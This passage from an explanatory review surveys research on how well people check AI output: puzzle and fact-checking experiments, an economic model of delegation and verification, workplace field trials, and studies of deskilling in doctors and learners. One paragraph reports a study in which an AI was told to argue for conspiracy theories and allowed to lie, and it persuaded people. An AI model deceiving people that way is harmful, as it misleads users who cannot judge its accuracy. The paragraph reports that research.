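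In the first experiment, 359 people worked on seven puzzles, and some of the participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0 percent of the puzzles where it was set to give the right answer and 31.5 percent of those where it was set to give the wrong one. They consulted it about half the time, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it in 79.8 percent of cases. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

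The 79.8 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to reach by themselves, and participants without AI got more than half the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. Their confidence averaged 77 percent, compared with 65 percent for people without it, and did not reliably fall as the chatbot made more errors. AI advice also makes people less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026).

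### Faster fact-checking

An earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), compared relying on an AI's explanation with reading the evidence. Eighty people recruited online judged claims that other people had based on Wikipedia facts and written to be deceptive. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Some participants saw only the claims. Others also saw Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's explanation of why the claim was true or false, or both. A final group saw ChatGPT argue each side. The model was GPT-3.5, now long out of date.

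People who saw only the claims judged 59 percent correctly. Passages raised this to 73 percent and explanations to 74 percent, but people with explanations took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for those with passages. The results differed greatly between claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly and those it had got wrong.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
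|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people did worse with its explanation than with no help. Adding the passages did not reliably fix this, although people took the time to read them. Giving people arguments for both sides made them less likely to accept ChatGPT's errors, but also less accurate when the ordinary explanation would have been right.

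On these figures, explanations help readers more than passages do, on average, if the AI is right more than about 70 percent of the time (0.19 ÷ 0.27). ChatGPT judged about 78 percent of the claims correctly, and a current model would do better. If people responded to a current model in the same way, reading the explanation would be a good choice for someone in a hurry, but they would still accept about two-thirds of the model's errors.

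Participants who caught an error without the passages often did so because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim about where a man died and was buried, then listed facts that confirmed it. People can notice a contradiction like this without knowing the subject. Newer models probably contradict themselves less, which would make their remaining errors harder for lay people to catch.

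### When AI makes people more accurate

These experiments also provide evidence that AI can help lay people. Si and colleagues found that explanations raised accuracy by 15 points overall, and participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment gained about 25 points when the chatbot was right. Yazan and colleagues cite a study by Kaiser et al. (2025) in which people using a chatbot visited fewer websites than people using a search engine but performed no worse. But they also cite an experiment by Kim et al. (2024) in which people with an AI answered medical questions less accurately than people without one, even though those with the AI could also search the web.

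AI can also change beliefs that people care about. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It persuaded people in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who heard the case against it. Their impression of the AI therefore did not protect them from being misled.

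The truth did have some advantages. Large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued against the theory, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguing for it. But on average, whether people moved towards the truth depended heavily on what the researchers had told the AI to do. People without expertise can gain a lot from an accurate AI without being able to tell that it is accurate.

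### Ability, motive or time

People fail to catch AI errors partly because they lack a motive to check. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they were right. When these participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for those without payment or feedback. Many participants could evidently have caught more errors than they did.

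However, the feedback also showed participants that the chatbot was often wrong, so the improvement can't be attributed to effort alone. In everyday use, people seldom find out so quickly that a chatbot's answer was wrong. If feedback caused most of the improvement, telling users about past errors might help more than urging them to be careful. Even after improving, participants still followed most of the wrong advice.

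When Shaw and Nave limited people to 30 seconds per puzzle in their second experiment, they followed wrong advice about as often as they did without a limit (72.3 and 74.6 percent). But under the limit, those who rejected the advice were less likely to find the right answer. More time therefore helps people who already doubt the AI to find the right answer, but it may not lead more people to doubt it.

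Outside the laboratory, people also have to fit checking around everything else they do. At the speeds Si and colleagues measured, checking ten claims a day by reading the passages would take 15 minutes longer than asking an AI. People can reasonably skip this for most questions, and a quicker way to check would help more than a reminder to check.

Ability is the hardest limit to remove. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who read the passages were right about only 54 percent of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, when guessing would give 50 percent. They had no time limit and spent about two and a half minutes on each claim, but some passages lacked the facts needed to settle the claim, so access was part of the problem too. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice. A habit of checking may be separate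 from ability, since Lau and colleagues found no link between scores on their questionnaire and scores on the same kind of test as Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

People can be trained to check AI's claims, but the checks can also be made easier. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out mathematically when someone with limited skill and time can test an AI's claim through a series of small checks. Suppose an AI draws up a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, and the schedule breaks one of them. Checking one requirement at random would find the fault only 1 percent of the time. If each check instead had at least an even chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI responded, five independent checks would miss it at most once in 32 times, provided the person made no mistakes.

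The model also allows for human mistakes. Each check is another chance to reject a true claim by accident, which limits how many are worth doing. No one has yet tested the theory with human participants, and many everyday questions don't break down into checks this neatly. Asking the AI to explain itself is often the easiest thing for a lay person to do, but under the theory an explanation counts as evidence only if it leads to something the person can test.

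## Does AI widen the gap between good and poor checkers?

Two people can use the same AI and catch very different shares of its errors. In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions much better than inexperienced radiologists did. As more work comes to consist of checking AI output, good checkers could become more valuable and poor checkers less so. In a recent economic model, this can happen even if everyone makes sensible choices. In field experiments, weaker performers did worse with AI in one setting and better in others. None of these experiments measured how well people could check before they were given the AI.

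### A model of delegating and checking

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) consider a worker, such as a county analyst, who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI. The analyst chooses *d*, the probability of delegating the task, and *s*, the effort they put into checking the AI's output, both between 0 and 1. If the analyst finds an error, they discard the output and do the task by hand.

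The chance of finding an error, if there is one, is φ(s). It is zero without any effort, and each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before. In the main example:

φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs)

Here α is the analyst's verification reliability, meaning how likely they are to detect an error for a given amount of effort. At full effort, an analyst with an α of 0.25 finds a third of the AI's errors, and one with an α of 1 finds two-thirds.

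If p_w is the analyst's own chance of getting a task right and p_a is the AI's, the overall chance of success is:

p(d, s) = (1 − d)p_w + d p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

The terms cover tasks the analyst does correctly by hand, tasks the AI gets right, and AI errors the analyst finds and corrects.

Effort counts as a cost. Doing a task by hand costs C_w. Delegating it costs C_a for running the AI and C_v(s) for checking, plus C_w if the analyst finds an error and has to redo the task, which happens with probability (1 − p_a)φ(s). The expected cost is the weighted average of the two options, with weight 1 − *d* on doing the task by hand and *d* on delegating it.

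The analyst and the county both want the task done correctly, but they weigh errors and effort differently:

Value to the analyst = b_W p − ℓ_W(1 − p) − cost

Value to the county = b_I p − ℓ_I(1 − p) − ξ cost

Each *b* is the benefit of success, each ℓ is the loss from failure, and ξ is the share of the analyst's effort that the county bears. Huang and colleagues set b_W to 8, ℓ_W to 6, b_I to 14, ℓ_I to 12 and ξ to 0.3. The analyst is therefore 14 better off succeeding than failing and the county is 26 better off, but the analyst bears all the effort and the county only 30 percent. If their interests were identical, access to AI could never leave the county worse off in this model, because the analyst could always keep working by hand.

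The numbers have no real-world units, and Huang and colleagues chose them to make the effects easy to see. The analyst gets 75 percent of tasks right and the AI 65 percent. Running the AI is free, and checking costs *s*. The cost of working by hand is 5(1 − β), where β is the analyst's efficiency, so it is 2 when β is 0.6.

| What the analyst does | Chance of success | Value to the analyst | Value to the county |
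|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks, with α = 1 (effort about 0.72) | 80% | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| Delegates and checks, with α = 2 (effort about 0.61) | 84% | 4.6 | 9.4 |

An analyst with no ability to check (α = 0) prefers to delegate because they value the effort saved more than the lost chance of success, but the county loses 2 points of value. An analyst with an α of 1 finds 59 percent of the AI's errors, which raises the chance of success by about 15 percentage points (0.35 × 0.59 × 0.75). Huang and colleagues plot α only from 0 to 1, but the model allows higher values. An analyst with an α of 2 puts in less effort and still finds 71 percent of the errors.

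Being able to check AI output was worth nothing when everyone worked by hand, so AI can reverse the ranking of two workers. Suppose a slower colleague needs 4 units of effort to do the task by hand but has an α of 1. Without AI, this colleague is worth 6.3 to the county, compared with 6.9 for the faster analyst who can't check. With AI, the slower colleague is worth 8.1 and the faster analyst 4.9.

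### Where behaviour jumps

Workers in the model end up working by hand, delegating without checking, or delegating and checking. They never delegate only some of their tasks, because the value of delegating is proportional to *d*. If delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too.

This can make behaviour change suddenly. The AI's success rate is 10 percentage points lower than the analyst's, so an analyst who delegates loses 1.4 per task (0.10 × 14). An analyst who can't check will therefore delegate as soon as the burden of working by hand exceeds 1.4. The county gets about 7.1 from an analyst just below that threshold and 4.9 from one just above it, even if the two were almost identical before AI.

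A small difference in checking ability can also cause a large difference in how much an analyst delegates. Suppose working by hand costs only 1. An analyst with an α just below 0.35 does everything by hand, while one with an α just above 0.35 delegates everything and checks it with an effort of about 0.75. Delegating suits the second analyst, but they don't check well enough for it to benefit the county, whose value drops from 7.2 to 7.0.

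The change from unchecked to checked delegation is gradual. When checking is worthwhile, the analyst's best level of effort is:

s = (√(2αK) − 1)/(2α), where K = (1 − p_a)[(b_W + ℓ_W)p_w − C_w]

K is what finding every AI error would be worth to the analyst, before counting the effort of checking. When working by hand takes an effort of 2, K is 2.975. If α is below about 0.17, the formula gives a negative number, so the analyst does not check. Above that, their checking effort rises smoothly from zero. The county's value also rises smoothly, from 4.9, but it doesn't get back to 6.9 until α reaches about 0.38. An analyst with an α of 0.3 checks the AI's work, but the county would still be better off if they worked by hand.

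Real workplaces probably have fewer sudden changes than this. Huang and colleagues show that if each further increase in delegation burdens the worker a little more than the last, some workers delegate only part of their work and the change becomes gradual. Even then, poor checkers can leave the institution worse off.

### When a better AI makes things worse

Suppose again that working by hand lowers the analyst's payoff by 1, and that the analyst cannot check the AI's work. With an AI that succeeds 65 percent of the time, the analyst works by hand and the county gets 7.2. If the county instead buys an AI that succeeds 70 percent of the time, the analyst delegates everything and the county gets 6.2.

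This happens because the analyst starts delegating when the AI's success rate passes 68 percent, but the county does not break even until the rate reaches 74 percent. An analyst who overestimates the AI starts delegating even earlier, which widens the harmful range.

Once the AI's success rate exceeds 74 percent, the county gains from having it even if the analyst never checks its work. The gap between good and poor checkers also shrinks when the AI is very reliable. For the analyst whose manual work costs 2, raising the AI's success rate from 65 to 90 percent cuts the difference in value between an α of 1 and an α of 0 from 3.7 to 0.4. The good checker puts in only about a fifth as much effort and finds 23 percent of the remaining errors instead of 59 percent. This resembles automation complacency, but here the worker checks less because they have worked out that checking a reliable AI is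 seldom worth the effort. A higher cost of failure would make more checking worthwhile.

The model probably makes checking look more useful than it is. It assumes that workers never reject correct output, but physicians in the dermatology study stuck with a wrong answer about a third of the time when the AI, CORA, was right. It also assumes that a worker who finds an AI error is as likely to succeed as on any other task, but tasks that the AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. In the same study, 70.8 percent of first answers were correct overall, compared with only 52 percent on the questions that CORA got wrong.

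Huang and colleagues also apply the model to one clinician who read chest X-rays with and without an AI. The clinician got 17 of 38 cases completely right alone and 15 with the AI, while the AI alone got 14. The researchers estimate from these figures and the time spent that the clinician caught about 9 percent of the AI's errors. That estimate depends on a difference of one case between the clinician with the AI and the AI alone. The researchers also chose the values for the hospital's benefits and losses themselves, and they assumed that the clinician had picked the best level of effort. The exercise shows how a hospital could turn its records into values for α and β, but it does not test whether people behave as the model predicts.

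### Business advice in Kenya

A 2023 field experiment in Kenya found a widening gap (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). It studied 640 people running small businesses such as farms, food stalls and internet cafés. Half could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice over WhatsApp. The others received a standard business guide, which only one participant later mentioned when describing changes to their business. The researchers asked about revenue and profit three times before the experiment and four times in the first two months or so after it began.

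The assistant had no detectable effect on average. But among owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median, those with the assistant did about 15 percent better than those without it, while among owners below the median, they did about 8 percent worse. The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10 percent. The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain. After Otis and colleagues corrected for running several tests, the p-values were 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain.

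Weaker and stronger owners sent similar messages and received similar advice, and a program trained to tell the groups apart from their messages did no better than guessing. The difference seems to lie in which of the roughly two dozen suggestions each owner acted on. When describing recent changes, about 51 percent of weaker owners with the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with about 39 percent of those without it. Stronger owners more often described changes that suited their particular business. One began renting out gaming accessories at an internet café, and another found other sources of power for blackouts.

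This looks like a difference in the ability to tell good advice from bad. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise to complement AI access. But the analysis of what owners wrote was exploratory, and a February 2024 draft by Otis and colleagues had a different explanation, that weaker owners asked for help with harder tasks. Stronger owners may also have had more money to spend on a good idea. A price cut that loses money for two months might later pay off by bringing in regular customers.

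The result also does not fit Huang and colleagues' basic model very well. The owners kept their own profits, so no institution bore the losses from their mistakes. In the basic model, workers who judge the AI's accuracy correctly can never end up worse off by using it. The weaker owners may have overestimated how good the advice was, which an extension of the model allows for. The Kenyan trial is therefore better evidence that judgement matters than that sensible people check too little because someone else bears the losses.

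### Where weaker workers gained

AI narrowed the gap in a much larger experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 customer service agents on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. All had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, about half had an AI assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. These agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

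Access to the assistant raised customer ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale for the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings, and lowered them by 0.28 points for the fifth with the highest. Customers of the highest-rated agents also became slightly more likely to return within three days with the same problem. Returns did not change reliably among the other agents, so it isn't clear that the weaker agents solved more problems, even though their ratings rose.

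The gain in the lowest fifth may be partly regression to the mean. Ratings for agents in that group who had the assistant rose from 2.18 to 2.98, a rise almost equal to the estimated effect. For that estimate to be right, equally weak agents without the assistant must have barely improved. That would be odd, because new agents usually get better with practice, and people selected for a month of poor ratings tend to do better the next month anyway. If the analysis compared the weakest agents with the trend for all agents, it would exaggerate both their gain and the loss among the strongest.

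The highest-rated agents do not seem to have spotted the AI's errors any better than the lowest-rated. Ni and colleagues compared the problem the assistant identified with the category the agent recorded at the end of the chat. Neither group was very selective. The highest-rated agents used the assistant in 19.7 percent of chats where the two matched and 15.5 percent where they did not, compared with 40.4 and 37.0 percent for the lowest-rated agents. But a mismatch is only a rough sign of an error, and an agent misled by a wrong suggestion might also record the wrong category, which would hide the mistake.

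Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how the best agents worked. Agents often handle several chats at once, and the highest-rated ones spent more time away from each customer when they used the assistant. They also replied more slowly later in the chat, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. The evidence for the extra time away is fairly weak (p < 0.1), and the experiment can't show that this time away caused the lower ratings. But if the explanation is right, AI can hurt skilled people's work for a reason unrelated to how well they check its output.

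Less experienced software developers also gained more from AI. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies randomly gave some developers earlier access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next piece of code as they typed. Those who used it completed about 26 percent more tasks a week. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 46 percent.

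Cui and colleagues found that newer and more junior developers were more likely to use Copilot and increased their output more, though this finding comes only from Microsoft, where they had data on 1,521 developers after exclusions. A completed task was a proposed change to the company's code, which another developer, often a more senior one, would review. The junior developers' gains may therefore have depended partly on senior colleagues who could still check their work. If so, rising output would add to those colleagues' workload.

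### Quick feedback and other explanations

The people in these trials found out about their mistakes at very different speeds.

| | Kenyan business owners | Alibaba agents | Software developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI offered | Open-ended business advice | A diagnosis and solution for one order | The next piece of code |
| Likely first sign of an error | Sales over the following weeks | The customer's next message | Code that fails to build, or a reviewer's comments |
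| Who gained more | Stronger performers | Weaker performers | Less experienced people |

Quick feedback plausibly protects poor checkers. A developer whose code won't build knows something is wrong without reading the code carefully. A shop owner who cuts prices may see sales change but can't tell how much came from the price, the weather or a new competitor. Feedback combined with payment also helped people reject wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment.

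The Alibaba results make this explanation less convincing. If quick customer replies had taught the weaker agents to recognise bad suggestions, those agents should have used mismatched suggestions much less often than matching ones, but the difference was only 3.4 percentage points. Feedback might still have helped them recover after sending a bad suggestion, but it did not clearly reduce the number of customers who came back with the same problem.

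Another possibility is that the advice in Kenya varied more in quality. Otis and colleagues point out that earlier experiments mostly gave people well-defined tasks on which the AI's suggestions were nearly all helpful or nearly all harmful. When almost every suggestion is good, someone who accepts them all does well. Alibaba's rules also restricted what agents could offer customers, which limited the damage a bad suggestion could do. Nothing stopped a Kenyan shop owner from cutting prices too far.

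The trials also grouped people by job performance or time in the job, which may not match how well they check. In the example from Huang and colleagues' model, all workers succeed 75 percent of the time by hand. Suppose instead that one worker succeeds only 60 percent of the time, at a cost of 2, and can't check at all. This worker is worth 3.0 to the county working by hand and 4.9 after delegating everything to the AI, because the AI is better at the task. The Alibaba and developer results are therefore compatible with the model, since the AI may have raised the weaker workers' performance without their checking much.

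AI can narrow the gap between people in how well they do a job while widening the gap in how well they notice the AI's errors. An employer that tracked only average performance would see the narrowing but could easily miss the widening.

To test whether quick feedback matters, researchers would need to measure people's checking ability before the trial, for example by counting how many planted errors each person finds in AI output. They could then give everyone the same AI and randomly vary how soon people learn about their mistakes. If feedback is the explanation, poor checkers should do much worse when it arrives late, and good checkers only slightly worse.

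## Does relying on AI erode the skills needed to check it?

In Huang and colleagues' model, an analyst's ability to check is fixed. In a real office it can change, because people learn to check partly by doing the work they now give to an AI.

An experienced county planner who has an AI analyze collision records may slowly lose the ability to spot a bad analysis (deskilling). A new planner who has always used AI may never gain that ability (never-skilling). If AI does the work of new planners, the county may stop hiring them and have nobody to replace the experienced ones when they retire.

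To show deskilling, researchers would need to test experts without AI before and after they start using it, and compare them with similar experts who never use it. To show never-skilling, they could give AI to some learners at random, take it away, and later test all the learners on finding errors. Showing that hiring is the problem is harder. Researchers would need evidence that AI made employers hire fewer beginners, and that the people those employers turned away didn't learn the work elsewhere.

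### Experienced doctors

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths with a camera. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen, but a doctor who can no longer find growths without help won't notice the ones the AI misses. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

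In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. Doctors then worked with it on some days and without it on others. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged about 28 years of experience. They found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months or so before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The 95 percent confidence interval for this 6-percentage-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5.

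However, the study had no comparison centres without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations before the AI arrived and 1,382 after, including those with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time. Osmani also doubts that doctors this experienced would lose skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

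The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but some details don't fit a general loss of skill very well. About two-thirds of the fall came from the five female doctors, whose combined rate dropped from an unusually high 37.5 percent to 22.4 percent, so regression to the mean may explain part of it. Doctors also found as many advanced adenomas as before, about 0.06 per examination. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, although AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points in a meta-analysis of 20 trials. Either the doctors had become less attentive even with AI, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

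Two other studies found no decline.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Okumura and colleagues studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025).

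| | Budzyń and colleagues (Poland) | Pedersen and colleagues (Norway) | Okumura and colleagues (Japan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all very experienced | 13, including 7 inexperienced | 53, no novices |
| Length of study | About 6 months | About 3½ years | 3 years |
| Examinations without AI | On some days, while using AI on others | Before AI and after giving it up | In rooms without AI |
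| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% before, 27.2% after. Inexperienced: 31.9% before, 36.3% after. Neither change was significant | Did not decline |

The Norwegian results make a lasting fall as large as the Polish one unlikely for experienced doctors. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds of finding a growth after giving up AI was 0.76 to 1.12 times the odds before, while the Polish estimate was 0.69. But Pedersen and colleagues counted only growths of at least 5 millimetres, so they would have missed a decline in finding smaller ones. The AI also hadn't improved the experienced doctors' detection rate while they used it, so they may never have depended on it. The inexperienced doctors had up to two years to get better at the job anyway, which could hide some loss of skill.

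Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Japanese results count somewhat against this, because detection without AI did not decline there even though the centre was still using AI in other rooms. But they come from one centre, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

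On this evidence, a lasting loss of skill among experts therefore looks doubtful, but a temporary loss of attention is still plausible. A temporary loss could matter just as much for checking AI, because doctors need to catch the AI's errors while they are using it.

Most of the evidence from programmers is self-reported. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2 percent of respondents named skill degradation as a problem, although 89.8 percent said they always or often verify AI-generated code. Respondents in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they spend less time reading documentation, stepping through code to see what it does, and reviewing colleagues' changes. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before. If these reports are accurate, programmers get less of some kinds of practice that help with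 checking, but the reports don't show that anyone has become worse at it.

### Learners

Experiments on learners provide stronger evidence. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who already programmed in Python, most of them for at least four years. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of Python tools that was new to them. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full, correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

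The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the group without it, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.01). The group with AI wasn't significantly faster either. The quiz tested whether people could find errors in code, work out what code does, and explain the ideas behind Trio, all of which a person needs to check AI-written code. The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

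Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap lasts or whether a few months of real work would close it. The researchers had also told everyone to work as fast as they could, which may have encouraged copying. How people used the AI seemed to matter a lot. Screen recordings showed six patterns of use. Average scores ranged from 65 to 86 percent in the three where people kept thinking for themselves, for example by asking for explanations, and from 24 to 39 percent in the other three. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

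Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned different versions of an AI tutor to high-school mathematics pupils in a trial with about 1,000 participants. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that pupils with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor scored 48 percent higher than pupils without AI on practice problems, but 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127 percent, and its users showed no detectable loss on the exam. This suggests that hints can prevent the harm, though the trial may have missed a small loss. The exam tested pupils' ability to do mathematics, which is not quite the same as the ability to find errors in an AI's working.

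Other trials Fan reviews differ on whether AI helps or harms learning overall. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of 211 participants an AI assistant and found that it raised their later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues (2026), in trials with 1,222 participants, found that AI lowered later performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The effect again depended on how people used the AI. The gains in the first study were mostly among people who asked for explanations, and the losses in the second were mostly among people who asked for solutions.

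These trials give good evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill when it does the work for them. They can't show how common this is, because they are small and cover particular settings. Fan points out that the companies with data on millions of conversations can see what people produce with AI, but not what they can do without it.

### When the assistant is always right

The assistant in Shen and Tamkin's experiment could have given correct answers throughout, which may have been part of the problem. Trattner (2026) argues in *Verification Learning Theory* that people can learn less from a more reliable assistant, because those who trust it copy its answers and get no practice at checking them.

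The theory covers people who see an AI's verdict while judging whether evidence supports a claim, and who then read a correct explanation from another source. Suppose a trainee has to decide whether the speed-limit article supports the county's memo. If the AI's verdict is that it doesn't, the trainee can copy that answer. But if asked what change to the study would make it support the memo, the trainee has to notice the speed bumps, even if the AI's verdict is right.

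When copying is possible, the theory assumes that people check less the more reliable they think the AI is. Their estimate combines what they have heard about it with what they have seen:

perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m)/(κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is the reliability they were told to expect, *n* is the number of verdicts they have seen, and *m* is how many of those were right. The initial statement carries as much weight as κ observed verdicts. Suppose someone hears that an AI is right 80 percent of the time, and κ is 5. After 20 correct verdicts in a row, their estimate rises to 96 percent, so they will check less than they did at the start.

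In the model, each check strengthens the person's memory of the rule it uses, such as looking for other changes that could explain a result. The memory fades over time. A check strengthens the memory just as much when the person gets the answer wrong, because the explanation afterwards corrects them. Reading the explanation without checking first adds only a small fraction, ε, of that strength.

Trattner simulated people who practised on 24 claims over three weekly sessions and took a test without AI 90 days later.

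| Practice condition | Average share of claims checked | Typical gain on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| AI is always right, and people know it | 16% | (baseline) |
| AI is always right, but people hear that it sometimes errs | 40% | 2.4 points |
| AI sometimes errs, and people know it | 57% | 3.6 points |
| AI is always right, but the task requires a check | 100% | 5.8 points |

Trattner simulated these people and collected no data. The model's assumptions guarantee that more checking leads to more learning, so the simulation can't test whether it does. Its numbers also depend heavily on values that nobody has measured. If reading an explanation teaches nearly as much as checking (ε close to 1), the gains almost disappear.

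Earlier experiments support some of the assumptions. People check an automated aid more after seeing it fail, and they tend to remember information better when they work it out than when they are told it. But people may keep copying an AI that they know makes mistakes, as many did in Shaw and Nave's experiment even when they received payment and feedback.

Even if the theory is correct, it isn't a reason to give learners a worse AI, because in the simulation a task that requires checking helps more than an AI that makes mistakes. The theory also doesn't cover skills people already have, or everyday use, where nobody explains the right answer afterwards. Trattner cites a month-long study by Rani and colleagues (2026) in which talking to an AI helped people judge claims while they had it, but they became less accurate at judging new claims without it. That is closer to the worry that relying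 on AI erodes skills, but the study had no comparison group, so something else may have caused the decline.

### The missing junior loop

Beginners can't learn on the job if nobody hires them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) calls this problem the "missing junior loop". When AI becomes cheaper than junior staff, firms give it the routine work through which juniors used to become experts. Years later, there are fewer experts to check what AI produces. Each firm may be acting sensibly, since it can hope to hire experts that others have trained.

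Catalini and colleagues describe how the stock of expertise, *S*, changes over time:

change in *S* = δ T_e^γ (T_m + σT_sim)^(1−γ) − dS

T_e is time spent on education, T_m is time spent doing the work, and T_sim is time spent on simulated practice. The factor σ, between 0 and 1, is how much an hour of simulation is worth compared with an hour of real work. γ is how much the skill depends on theory, δ is how efficiently people learn, and *d* is the rate at which expertise disappears.

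Suppose real work is the only practice available and AI reduces it by three-quarters. If theory and practice matter equally (γ = 0.5), people gain new expertise at half the old rate, and the stock of expertise eventually falls by half. If the skill is mostly theoretical (γ = 0.8), the stock falls by only about a quarter. With no practice, nobody gains expertise, however much education they have. Catalini and colleagues think that realistic simulations could prevent this and that AI could help build them.

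This equation is assumed rather than estimated from data on how people become experts, and its form makes practice indispensable. It also leaves out anything juniors might learn by checking AI output. If checking teaches them as much as doing the work themselves, the stock of expertise need not shrink.

Some evidence suggests that beginners' jobs are disappearing. Catalini and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who documented falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. Fan cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) on declines in junior hiring at firms that have adopted AI.

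This fits the missing junior loop, but AI may not be the cause. Many of the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, also hired heavily when interest rates were low. When firms cut back, they often start by not replacing junior staff, whether or not they use AI. Firms that adopt AI may also have already been trying to cut costs. Comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times would help, because if AI is the cause, junior hiring should fall soon after each firm adopts it.

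AI could also make beginners more attractive to employers. In the trials at Alibaba and Microsoft, weaker or newer workers gained the most from AI. A firm whose juniors produce more might hire more of them, though it might decide it needs fewer.

A fall in junior jobs doesn't show that there is already a shortage of people who can check AI output. Some of those who miss out will learn elsewhere, and a shortage might take a decade or more to appear. It could also develop without showing up in hiring data, because a firm can keep hiring juniors who pass all their work to an AI and learn very little from it.

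### What people can afford to lose

Some skills matter much less for checking than others. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because syntax errors are easy to fix with an AI or a web search. A programmer who forgets a command's exact syntax may still notice that a program deletes the wrong files. Forgetting how files and permissions work would be a more serious obstacle to checking.

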